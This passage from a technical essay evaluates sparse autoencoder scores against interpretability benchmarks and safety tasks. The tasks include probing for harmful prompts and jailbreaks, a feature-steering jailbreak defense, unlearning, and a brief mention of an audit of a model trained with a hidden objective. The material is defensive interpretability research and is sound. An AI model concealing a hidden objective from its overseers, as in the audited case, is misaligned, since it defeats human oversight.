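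The first theorem is that lowering $P_0$ can never lower the required rate. This is not very informative, because the same would hold for any third score. Any extra requirement leaves fewer SAEs to choose from. The theorem also allows the extra rate required for monosemanticity to be zero.

To find out when the price is positive, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello simplify the problem. Concepts are perpendicular and either present or absent, with a fixed strength of 1. The SAE has no offsets, and each feature adds either one concept or the plain sum of several. Consider a monosemantic SAE that never reports an absent concept. Each concept that is present either gets reported, which adds 1 to the rate, or gets left out, which adds 1 to the squared error. So

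$$D + R = \text{the expected number of concepts present}$$

A monosemantic SAE adds 1 to the rate for each concept it reports, but a mixed feature can do better by reporting two concepts for the same increase.

The smallest interesting case has three concepts and a dictionary of two features, both of which may be active at once. Suppose the best monosemantic dictionary represents concepts $j$ and $k$ and leaves out $i$. The alternative has one feature for $k$ and a merged feature that is active when $i$ and $j$ are both present. The merged dictionary has the lower error when

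$$p_{ij} + p_{ijk} > p_j + p_{jk}$$

where each $p$ is the probability that exactly the listed concepts are present. The left side is how often $i$ and $j$ occur together, and the right side is how often $j$ occurs without $i$. The merged feature gains an error of 1 less whenever both are present, and loses 1 whenever $j$ appears alone or only with $k$.

For example, suppose $i$ is rain, which occurs on 15% of inputs, $j$ is wind, on 18%, and $k$ is law, on 20%. Rain and wind occur together on 12% of inputs, and wind occurs without rain on 6%. Merging gives a lower error because 0.12 is more than 0.06. The monosemantic dictionary misses all the rain, for an error of 0.15. The merged one misses rain without wind (3%) and wind without rain (6%), for an error of 0.09. Its L0 is also lower, at 0.32 against 0.38, so it dominates the monosemantic dictionary.

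### How far the theory reaches

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello conclude that joint occurrence drives this mixing and that correlation is at best a proxy for it. Their inequality supports the weaker claim that, for sparse concepts, positive correlation is necessary but not sufficient for merging to lower the error. The inequality holds when more than half of the inputs with wind also have rain. If rain is present on less than half of all inputs, as any sparse concept is, this implies a positive correlation. But if rain occurs on 1% of all inputs and 30% of windy ones, merging doesn't lower the error despite the strong correlation.

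In the five-concept experiment in *Sparse but Wrong*, mixing disappeared when the correlation was zero, even though the concepts still often occurred together. Those SAEs had offsets, and an offset can supply the average amount of a missing concept on every input. Another feature can help with the remaining variation around that average only if the two concepts are correlated. The theory sets all offsets to zero, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

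Letting strengths vary weakens the case for merging. Suppose the strengths of rain and wind vary independently around 1 with a standard deviation of $s$. The merged feature can't represent changes in their ratio, which adds $0.12\,s^2$ to its error. In the example, the dictionary with the merged feature still has a lower error than the monosemantic dictionary for any $s$ below 1.

The least realistic assumption is that concepts are perpendicular, since directions overlap in superposition. The researchers also ran an experiment without this assumption, training TopK SAEs on 20 concepts in six dimensions with an extra penalty on polysemanticity. Requiring purer features again raised L0 or the error. But an average input contained only 0.6 concepts, so the setup is still far from a language model.

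They also conclude that reducing polysemanticity without giving up rate or distortion requires different training data, not a better architecture or optimizer. This follows only for SAEs that are already on the frontier. In a version of SynthSAEBench with deeper trees, standard L1 SAEs did poorly on both reconstruction and concept matching, while JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs did better at the same L0. Existing SAEs can apparently still improve on rate, distortion and polysemanticity at once.

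### Whether bits do better than L0

The theory uses L0 as the rate, and replacing L0 with a proper bit count sometimes reverses its conclusion about which dictionary is better. Suppose a first concept appears alone on 40% of inputs and with a second concept on another 40%, and the second never appears alone. The correct dictionary, with one feature for each concept, has an L0 of 1.2. A dictionary with one feature for "first only" and another for "both" has an L0 of 0.8, and both dictionaries have zero error. When each feature is coded separately, the correct dictionary takes 1.69 bits and the other takes 1.94, so the correct one has the shorter code despite its higher L0.

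For rain and wind, the bit count agrees with L0. The table also includes two wider dictionaries, which the theory excluded because it allowed at most two features.

| Dictionary | L0 | Squared error | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind; law | 0.38 | 0.15 | 1.40 |
| Rain and wind merged; law | 0.32 | 0.09 | 1.25 |
| Rain; wind; law | 0.53 | 0 | 2.01 |
| Rain only; wind only; both; law | 0.41 | 0 | 1.77 |

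With two features, the merged dictionary has the lower error and the shorter message. A wider dictionary and a strict tolerance remove the error but don't recover the three true concepts. The rule then selects the four-feature dictionary, for the same reason it selected splitting earlier.

The simplest case, in which two features always occur together, is also the hardest to judge. Suppose rain and wind occur on the same 10% of inputs, always with the same strength. One merged feature takes 0.469 bits per input, and two separate features take 0.938. The reconstructions are identical, so the merged feature scores better on both L0 and bit count.

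The merged feature is arguably wrong, because rain and wind are different things and later layers of the network may use one direction without the other. Strengthening the merged feature to study rain also adds wind. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that such mixtures help explain the disappointing results of steering with SAE features, since strengthening a mixed feature can push the network toward combinations it never saw in training, such as a token that is a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish at once.

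Arguably, the data contain no second concept to find. Every activation contains the same sum of the two directions. That sum can be split in two in infinitely many ways, and nothing in the activations favors rain and wind over any other pair. The researcher knows the correct split only because they generated the data, so it seems unfair to fault a dictionary for missing a distinction that the data don't contain.

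Only evidence from outside those activations could decide between these views. In a different collection of texts, the wind may blow on dry days, and the merged feature will then reconstruct the activations badly. Dorrell reports a result that may be related: real SAEs satisfy the conditions for an optimal dictionary on their training dataset, and increasingly violate them on datasets that differ more from it. A researcher can also change the activation along the rain direction alone and watch the network's predictions. If rain and wind affect the predictions differently, the merged feature misdescribes the network, even though it gives the shortest description of the training data.

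## Checking the scores against interpretability benchmarks

For real networks, researchers test SAEs on tasks that a good dictionary ought to make easier. If SAEs with fewer active features and lower error also do better on these tasks, then the usual scores, and bit counts built from them, are a reasonable guide to interpretability. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with SAEBench. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, with about 4,000 to 65,000 features and an L0 from 20 to 1,000, and scored them on eight metrics:

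| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the network still predicts text when the reconstructions replace its activations |
| Automated interpretability | How well a language model can predict which texts activate a feature, given a written description of it |
| Sparse probing | How accurately a classifier can recognize a labeled concept, such as a profession, from one to five features |
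| Feature absorption | How much a feature for a word's first letter misses because more specific features have taken over |
| RAVEL | Whether editing features can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting a few features stops a profession classifier from relying on gender |
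| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting the features for one category harms the classifier for that category but not the others |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes knowledge of dangerous biology and leaves other knowledge intact |

Some of the researchers also explored an evaluation based on minimum description length, but it isn't one of SAEBench's eight evaluations. SAEBench therefore tests L0 and error against the other metrics, but tests bits only indirectly.

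### Matryoshka SAEs

The frontier and the benchmarks differ most clearly on Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) designed to reduce absorption. Their paper, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, gives an example of absorption from a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 features had one for female words, which was active on "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature was no longer active on "Lily", because "Lily" had its own feature.

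A Matryoshka SAE orders its features and has to reconstruct the activation several times, each time with a longer initial part of the list:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{m_j} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_{m_j}$ is the reconstruction from only the first $m_j$ features. Bussmann and colleagues used five nested dictionaries, the smallest with 2,048 features and the largest with all 65,536.

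The earlier example, in which a text about a bird has the activation $a + b$, shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains "animal" but not "bird". If "animal" stays off for birds, that dictionary reconstructs nothing and has a squared error of 2. If "animal" is on, the error is 1. An ordinary SAE has no such reason to keep "animal" on, since its "bird" feature can supply both directions. However, the smallest dictionaries are narrow, so they may be prone to the hedging that Chanin and colleagues found in narrow SAEs.

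On Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features used per first letter | 3 | 1 |

The Matryoshka SAE loses two points of variance explained and nearly eliminates absorption on this test. Training took about 50% longer.

A bit count based only on L0 and width would miss the Matryoshka SAE's advantage. Both SAEs have 65,536 features with 40 active, so each message takes about 761 bits if each activation strength takes 7 bits. If the message also corrects the remaining error, the Matryoshka SAE needs about 115 more bits than the other SAE, assuming that the errors are Gaussian and spread evenly over the 2,304 dimensions. A count based on actual feature frequencies could give a different answer, because Matryoshka SAEs keep broad features that are often active.

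The pattern in SAEBench is similar. Matryoshka SAEs came fifth of the seven designs on loss recovered at an L0 below 100, but they were the best on absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP at an L0 between 40 and 200. Karvonen and colleagues reported a margin of 30–40% on absorption and SCR. The advantage often disappeared at higher L0, and there was no SCR advantage on Pythia-160M, possibly because such a small model represents the tested concepts only weakly. Karvonen also worked on the Matryoshka paper, so the SAEBench results aren't fully independent of that paper's results.

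### Width and sparsity

In most designs, wider dictionaries scored better on loss recovered and automated interpretability but worse on absorption and SCR, though Matryoshka SAEs mostly avoided this decline. The decline is a problem for choosing width by minimum description length. In the rough calculation for GPT-2, that rule selected a TopK SAE with 12,288 features over one with 3,072. If the SAEBench results carry over to GPT-2, the wider SAE probably has more absorption.

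The best L0 also depended on the metric. Automated interpretability scores were often better at low L0, while TPP and RAVEL scores were best above 400. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise, but they argue against combining the metrics into a single score because the weights would be arbitrary. Adding prediction loss to the rate also required an arbitrary weight.

### How reliable the benchmarks are

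A disagreement with a benchmark counts against the frontier only if the benchmark is sound. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six SAEBench evaluations, five of which are in the table above. The sixth, sae-probes, is a later version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and tunes each classifier more carefully. Chanin also co-authored SAEBench.

To measure noise, Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. If the five scores have a standard deviation of $s$, two SAEs with one run each must differ by about $3.93\,s$ for the difference to be significant at the 95% level. This is more than the usual two standard deviations because both scores are noisy and five runs give only a rough estimate of the noise.

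| Evaluation | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features deleted | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features deleted | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is nearly as large as the score itself.

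An evaluation with low noise may still fail to distinguish similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each and calculated 34 scores for them. Only seven scores differed between variants by clearly more than chance. Four of these measured reconstruction, and the others were RAVEL and two versions of sae-probes. On SCR with 10 features deleted, a different variant scored best for each seed. The variants may really be about equally good, in which case there was little to detect. But many papers on new SAE designs report differences of this size.

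Chanin also found that, with 500 features deleted, SCR and TPP fell during training, so an almost untrained SAE scored better than a finished one. This alone doesn't prove that the tests are unsound, because training for sparsity can increase absorption, and a sound test of disentanglement might then show a real decline.

The results on synthetic data are harder to dismiss. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, where the true concepts are known, and compared each benchmark's ranking with how closely the dictionary vectors matched the true directions. For sparse probing on tasks that combined several concepts, the rank correlation was between 0.55 and 0.82, depending on how many features the classifier could use. For TPP with 10 features deleted, it was $-0.03$. For SCR, it was 0.65 with 10 features deleted but $-0.64$ with 500 deleted. Even with 10 deleted, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored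 higher on SCR than an SAE that Chanin had built from the true concepts.

Chanin concludes that researchers should stop using TPP and SCR, and that sae-probes is the most reliable of the six. This weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs, since TPP and SCR were two of the five benchmarks they won. Their wins on RAVEL, sparse probing and absorption still count, although Chanin didn't audit absorption. Matryoshka SAEs also detected the true concepts best in SynthSAEBench, so their advantage is probably real.

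Another of Chanin's checks shows a limit of sae-probes. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a trained SAE for Gemma 2 2B, so that each feature was still active on the same texts but added the wrong vector to the reconstruction. A second control had random weights and the same L0 as the original.

| Evaluation | Trained SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
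| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder makes the reconstructions useless but leaves the top three scores unchanged, because those evaluations use only the encoder. In coding terms, sae-probes tests whether the message contains recognizable concepts, but it doesn't test the codebook, which is the decoder. The random SAE scores about 0.745 on sae-probes, so a score of 0.75 would be only slightly better than random.

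### Testing the benchmarks with a theorem

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* instead checks the benchmarks against its own theory. According to the theory, tightening the limits on an SAE's L0 and error raises the lowest polysemanticity it can reach or leaves it unchanged. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello therefore compared pairs of SAEs from SAEBench in which one SAE was better on L0 or error and no worse on the other. They expected that SAE to be more polysemantic and counted a violation whenever a benchmark rated it less polysemantic.

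On TopK SAEs for Gemma, automated interpretability violated the expected order in 89% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from a random score. Sparse probing did best, at 35%. The paper concludes that no widely used metric clearly tracks polysemanticity and that automated interpretability may be an unreliable measure of it.

This conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem, which is about the best SAE available within a budget, not about how any two particular SAEs compare. Suppose SAE A has an L0 of 1, no error and perfectly monosemantic features, while SAE B is badly trained, with an L0 of 2, an error of 1 and mixed features. By the audit's rule, A should be more polysemantic than B, so the audit would count a violation even if it used the true polysemanticity. The theorem still holds because A also fits within B's looser budget, so the lowest polysemanticity available is zero under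 both budgets.

The theorem also doesn't show whether a measure is good, because it would hold for any third score, even one unrelated to the SAE's quality.

The pairs may explain much of the result. Among SAEs of one design and width, error normally falls as L0 rises, so one SAE should rarely be at least as good as another on both measures. Most of the pairs therefore probably differ in width or amount of training. Karvonen and colleagues found that automated interpretability generally rises with width, which would produce many violations whether or not the scores are accurate.

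The audit is still informative if one ignores the expected order. A "violation" means that the SAE with the better L0 and error also had the better benchmark score, so the violation rate shows how often the frontier and the benchmark agree:

| Benchmark | Agreement, TopK | Agreement, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 89% | 99% |
| SCR | 61% | 86% |
| Absorption | 48% | 77% |
| Feature splitting | 44% | 41% |
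| Sparse probing | 35% | 71% |

For ReLU SAEs, a better position on the frontier usually went with better benchmark scores. For TopK SAEs, it predicted automated interpretability scores well but predicted sparse probing scores worse than chance. Each SAE appears in many pairs, so the percentages rest on less independent evidence than they seem to. Even so, automated interpretability and sparse probing disagree too much to both be good measures of the same quality.

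### Explanation scores for random networks

Automated interpretability agrees with the frontier most often, which would support the frontier if the score measured what researchers care about. In SAEBench, a language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description of it. A language model then uses the description to predict which of 14 new texts activate the feature. Four of these are chosen because they activate it, and the other 10 are chosen at random. If none of the random texts activates the feature, a judge that always answered "inactive" would be right 71% of the time. Chanin's random SAE scored about the same, at 0.694, and the trained one scored only about 0.1 higher.

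In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In many settings, features from the random copies, which had learned nothing about language, had explanation scores similar to those from the trained models, especially in the larger models. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, and the scores fell to near chance.

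The control and the random copies may differ because a random network still turns the same token into a consistent pattern, so an SAE can learn a feature for a single word, which is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. In the trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in the random copies it generally stayed low. The explanation score doesn't reflect this difference because it measures how predictable a feature is, not whether the network learned to compute it.

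Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Pythia-1B, using a different scoring method. The trained network's SAEs scored only slightly higher than the random network's on automated interpretability but much higher on sparse probing. Part of the probing gap comes from the networks themselves, since classifiers using the full activations reached 94% accuracy on the trained network and 84% on the random one.

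### Random dictionaries

A related test keeps the trained network but randomizes the dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with the decoder vectors frozen at their random initial values, so only the other parameters could learn. In a looser "soft-frozen" version, each decoder vector could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its initial value.

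The soft-frozen SAEs scored about as well as ordinary ones. A soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained version, and on RAVEL the soft-frozen SAEs matched or beat the ordinary ones. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current metrics can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

However, a soft-frozen dictionary is far from random. A vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that point. By comparison, the closest of 73,728 random vectors in 2,304 dimensions typically has a similarity of only about 0.09 to a given direction. Training can therefore still change each vector substantially.

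The fully frozen decoder is a better test, and the results depend on the metric. At an L0 of 225, the frozen BatchTopK SAE matched the trained one on single-feature sparse probing, with both scoring 0.70. This fits Chanin's result with the shuffled decoder, because sparse probing uses only the encoder, which could still learn here. On RAVEL, which uses the decoder, the frozen SAEs reached 0.57–0.62, while fully trained ones reached 0.72–0.74.

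Fully trained SAEs and those with a frozen random decoder differed most clearly in reconstruction. At an L0 of 160, a fully trained JumpReLU SAE explained 85% of the variance, while one with a frozen decoder explained 58%. If the errors are Gaussian and evenly spread, correcting the frozen SAE's extra error would take about 1,700 bits per token. A random dictionary that passes sparse probing would therefore easily fail a test based on a description length that includes the error.

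But low error doesn't guarantee a good dictionary either. Korznikov and colleagues also trained four SAE designs on synthetic data with 3,200 concepts, some much more common than others. All four had 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20, and all explained about 71% of the variance, so they were at almost the same point on the frontier. Yet TopK recovered 43% of the concepts, while the other three recovered only 7–9%.

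Explanation scores can at least identify an untrained SAE. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), a randomly initialized TopK SAE scored 0.54 and 0.55 on two versions of the test, close to chance.

### Scoring features without explanations

A low automated interpretability score can mean either that a feature is confusing or that a clear feature was described badly. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), from the research group EleutherAI, avoids this problem by leaving out the description. In its main test, intruder detection, a judge sees several texts that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and has to find the odd one out. This should be easy if the feature stands for something recognizable.

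Language models and people largely agreed on which features passed, with a correlation of 0.84 between their scores. The human results had a correlation of only 0.50 with detection, the kind of explanation score that SAEBench uses, and 0.48 with a test that takes less compute, in which a small model compares the texts by similarity. Intruder detection therefore seems to be a better substitute for human judgment than the standard detection score. But it probably doesn't solve the problem that Heap and colleagues found, because a feature for a single word would also make the intruder easy to spot.

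The researchers also found that features were easier to recognize from texts that activated them strongly than from texts that activated them weakly. Identifying an active feature takes the same number of bits in either case, so even if a dictionary's features look clear in their strongest examples, much of its message may still describe weak activations that people can't interpret.

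## Testing the scores against safety-relevant uses

SAEBench's tasks stand in for jobs people want SAEs to do, such as catching harmful requests, changing a model's behavior, removing dangerous knowledge and finding problems that nobody thought to look for. Most of these jobs can also be done by a simpler method. If the usual scores are a good guide to usefulness, SAEs with better sparsity, error or bit counts should do these jobs better, and the best SAEs should beat the simpler methods.

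### Detecting concepts and harmful requests

A linear probe, the simple method for detection, is a classifier trained directly on the activations. An SAE probe instead uses the strengths of a few features, as in SAEBench's sparse probing. Researchers hoped that SAE probes would learn from fewer examples and work better on unfamiliar text, because a classifier limited to a few concepts is less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

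In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes on 113 yes/no datasets, mostly with Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on as few as two examples, made one class much rarer than the other, and flipped up to half of the labels. When data were scarce or unbalanced, adding SAE probes to five standard methods and choosing whichever method did best on validation data gave no meaningful gain on average. SAE probes also did worse than logistic regression when labels were noisy or when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature recognized the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but its AUC was only 0.64 on a test set translated into French.

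How often SAE probes win also depends on the strength of the ordinary probes they are compared with. SAE probes that used only the last token of a prompt won on 2.2% of datasets. With the whole prompt, they won on 19.6%, but this fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could use the whole prompt too.

At a given width, SAEs with a higher L0 gave better probes, and width itself made little difference. Two SAEs with 131,072 features each had L0s of 114 and 193. At 7 bits per strength, their messages take about 2,100 and 3,400 bits. Better detection therefore went with longer messages, and someone who minimized bits at a loose tolerance would tend to pick a worse SAE for detection. Progress on the frontier didn't clearly improve the probes either. Across eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, newer designs made slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically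 significant.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in March 2025 for one safety task, recognizing harmful intent in a user's prompt. They trained probes on harmful and harmless prompts, some with jailbreaks (text meant to get around a model's refusals). They tested the probes on other datasets with new jailbreaks and with new instructions that make a dangerous-looking prompt harmless, such as a request to repeat it in capital letters. A linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, with an AUC above 0.999 even on the new data. Probes on about 20 SAE features did well on data like the training data but distinctly worse on the new data. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

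They also trained ordinary linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions. This lowered the AUC, compared with a probe on the original activations, by only 0.0018 on test data like the training data but by 0.048 on the new data. The AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so on the new data the probe on reconstructions got about 5% of such pairs wrong, compared with less than 0.1% for the original probe.

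Marks, an interpretability researcher, objects that sparse probing is a poor test of SAEs because even a perfect SAE might not give probes that generalize better. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, and Smith and colleagues had also come to doubt that it is. The objection doesn't apply to the probes on reconstructions, which can use every direction in the reconstruction. Their lower accuracy means the SAE dropped or distorted information that the original probe used.

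### Steering

AxBench, a 2025 steering benchmark, tests how well a method can make a model bring a concept such as baseball into its answers. A language model gives each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so an answer that scores zero on any one gets zero overall. Fine-tuning the model and asking for the concept in the prompt both beat steering with SAE features on this benchmark.

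Wang, Hu and colleagues asked in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (2026, first released in October 2025) whether SAEs with more interpretable features steer better. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of L0 from about 50 to 820, all with 16,384 features. They measured interpretability with SAEBench's automated score and steering with AxBench. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs of SAEs that both scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

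The correlation was 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42), so the two scores agreed on about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. It was 0.54 among SAEs with an L0 near 50 and disappeared at high L0. But each L0 group mixed three language models, and each group for a single language model mixed six levels of L0. Some of the correlation could therefore come from one language model being easier both to interpret and to steer.

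The choice of features affected steering more than the choice of SAE design. Before any selection, the five designs had average steering scores between 0.12 and 0.14 on Gemma 2 2B. Wang and colleagues then selected the features whose amplification most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised the average to 0.33 and also more than doubled it on the other two models, although part of the gain may come from keeping the best-performing group of features for each SAE. With the selected features, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, indistinguishable from zero.

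Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, also got much better results by choosing features more carefully. They matched SAE features for Gemma 2 9B to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. On several sites, the chosen features steered about as well as AxBench's fine-tuning baseline, but not as well as prompting. SAEs with an L0 of about 10 had no clear advantage over those with a higher L0.

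The most direct test of the usual scores comes from a defense against jailbreaks. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) compares how strongly the words of a harmful request activate each feature with and without a jailbreak around them. When the model is in use, the method shifts the features that changed most consistently back toward their strengths without the jailbreak. The table gives safety scores out of 100 on 12 kinds of jailbreak. The two steering methods are shown at their safest settings that lowered the model's score by no more than 10 points on each of three tests of general usefulness.

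| Model | No defense | Reminder in the prompt | Steering without an SAE | Steering with an SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 60.1 | 60.4 | 63.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 63.8 | 70.1 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 77.3 | 67.4 | 74.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 | 64.1 | 57.3 | 70.4 |

SAE steering beat ordinary steering on all four models, though only barely on Gemma 2 9B. On Llama, a reminder to behave safely did better than either kind of steering and didn't change average usefulness, while SAE steering lowered it by about 4 points. On Qwen, a fine-tuning method that used about twice as much training data scored 79.5 and reduced usefulness less than SAE steering did. SAEs are competitive here, but they don't always beat simpler methods.

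Assogba and colleagues then repeated the defense with 13 SAEs from the same layer that had different sparsity levels. Neither L0 nor unexplained variance was consistently related to the balance between safety and usefulness. They suspect that this balance depends on whether the SAE contains directions useful against the jailbreaks in question.

The way they steer helps explain why reconstruction error matters so little. They change the feature strengths from $z$ to $z'$, decode, and then add back the part of the activation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct:

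$$\tilde{x} = \hat{x}(z') + \big(x - \hat{x}(z)\big) = x + \sum_i (z'_i - z_i)\,d_i$$

The reconstruction error cancels, leaving only the directions of the changed features and the size of each change. An SAE that misses half of the variance can therefore still steer well if it has the few directions needed. Jørgensen and Hansen add the error back in the same way, and Wang and colleagues add the feature's direction directly to the activation.

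### Removing knowledge

In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) studied how SAE width affects unlearning. They fine-tuned four language models on facts about invented authors, then suppressed the features most specific to one author. Their score, selectivity, is the rise in loss on facts about that author divided by the rise in loss on facts about the others.

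| Width | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 large | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 2.34 | 2.55 | 1.08 | 3.08 |
| 16K | 2.17 | 2.62 | 4.32 | 4.35 |
| 64K | 2.03 | 3.48 | 5.52 | 6.06 |

Wider SAEs were much more selective on the two largest models and slightly less so on GPT-2 small. Hatua and colleagues suggest that wider SAEs help when they separate the target author's features from those of the other authors. In GPT-2 large and Llama, the two sets of active features overlapped less in wider dictionaries. In GPT-2 small, the overlap stayed at about 96%.

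Reconstruction error could also explain part of this. The paper describes running the rest of the network on the edited reconstruction, without adding back what the SAE failed to reconstruct, and measuring both increases in loss against the original model. Suppose that suppressing features raises the loss by 0.5 on the target author and 0.1 on the others, a selectivity of 5. If imperfect reconstruction adds 1.0 to both, the selectivity falls to $1.5/1.1$, or about 1.4. A wider SAE with lower reconstruction error would then appear more selective even if it separated the authors no better. Measuring both increases against the model running on the unedited reconstruction would remove this effect.

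Whichever explanation is right, L0 alone and the length of the feature code both predict these results poorly. Going from 4K to 64K features at the same L0 adds four bits for each active feature, and on the larger models the longer code came with better results.

Invented authors make a clean test because the models can't have learned about them anywhere else. Dangerous knowledge is harder to isolate, since much of it overlaps with ordinary biology or chemistry. Kantamneni and colleagues cite an earlier study in which suppressing SAE features removed knowledge about bioweapons less effectively than simpler methods.

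### Looking for unknown behavior

Detection, steering and unlearning all start with a concept that someone has already named. Peng and colleagues argue that this is why SAEs do badly on these tasks, and that their strength is finding concepts that nobody has named. They point to studies that used SAEs to find which concepts predict whether people click on a headline, or which concepts a language model represents while adding two numbers. A linear probe can't answer such questions because training one requires examples already labeled for the concept.

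The division has exceptions. The jailbreak defense is a partly successful use of SAEs for a known purpose, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge other successes of that kind. Simple methods can also help with discovery. In Anthropic's 2025 audit of a model with a hidden objective, semantic search, which finds texts by their meaning, was a good baseline for the SAE-based approach. Marks, who worked on the audit, concludes that understanding training data without interpretability tools was easier than he and his colleagues had realized.

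Both probing studies found SAEs useful for spotting flaws in datasets. A feature for question marks led Smith and colleagues to notice that only their harmless examples contained questions. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated human from AI-written text by its final punctuation. They could have found the same flaw by running an ordinary probe over a large collection of text and looking at which tokens it responded to most strongly.

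Marks expects most of the value of interpretability to come from a different kind of problem, where people know what they want to remove but have no data that isolates it. One example is a profession classifier that relies on gender, as in SAEBench's SCR test. A person can read descriptions of the features the classifier uses and delete the features about gender, without any examples labeled by gender. But deleting gendered words from the text also works well in this case, so the example isn't strong evidence that SAEs are necessary.

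These examples don't compare dictionaries with different sparsity, error or description length, so they can't show which scores matter for discovery. Missing features are probably a bigger problem in discovery than in detection. Someone with labels can train a probe on the raw activations instead of using the SAE, but someone looking for unknown concepts will never see a feature that the dictionary lacks.

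### A feature active once in a million tokens

Many concepts that matter for safety are rare in ordinary text, so they barely affect averages over it. The earlier GPT-2 example had 25,000 features, with 65 of them active and 7% of the variance unexplained. Suppose one feature stands for nerve agents and is active on one token in a million. On those tokens, leaving it out adds an error equal to 5% of the average variance, which is large for one feature.

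Averaged over all tokens, leaving it out raises the unexplained variance from 7% to 7.000005%. The feature adds 0.000001 to L0. Using the entropy formula and 7 bits for the strength, it adds

$$H(10^{-6}) + 7 \times 10^{-6} \approx 0.000028 \text{ bits per token}$$

to a message of about 1,107 bits. By comparison, the standard deviation of 2 percentage points between Choi and colleagues' training runs is 400,000 times the effect of this feature.

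The dictionary also has limited room, so including the nerve-agent feature can mean leaving out another. Suppose the other feature represents a detail of comma usage, is active on one token in a thousand, and removes an error of only 0.01% each time.

| Feature | Active on | Error removed when active | Average error removed | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve agents | 1 token in 1,000,000 | 5% | 0.000005% | 0.000028 |
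| Comma usage | 1 token in 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.00001% | 0.018 |

If the dictionary has room for only one, training on average error favors the comma feature, which removes twice as much error overall. Jørgensen and Hansen likewise expect reconstruction loss to favor frequent topics, and got better results when they ignored Stack Exchange tags that appeared fewer than 50 times.

Counting bits is fairer to rare features in one respect. The nerve-agent feature removes over 300 times as much error per bit as the comma feature, so a perfectly precise trade-off between bits and error would keep it. But in a comparison of two real dictionaries, random differences elsewhere would be much larger than the effect of either feature.

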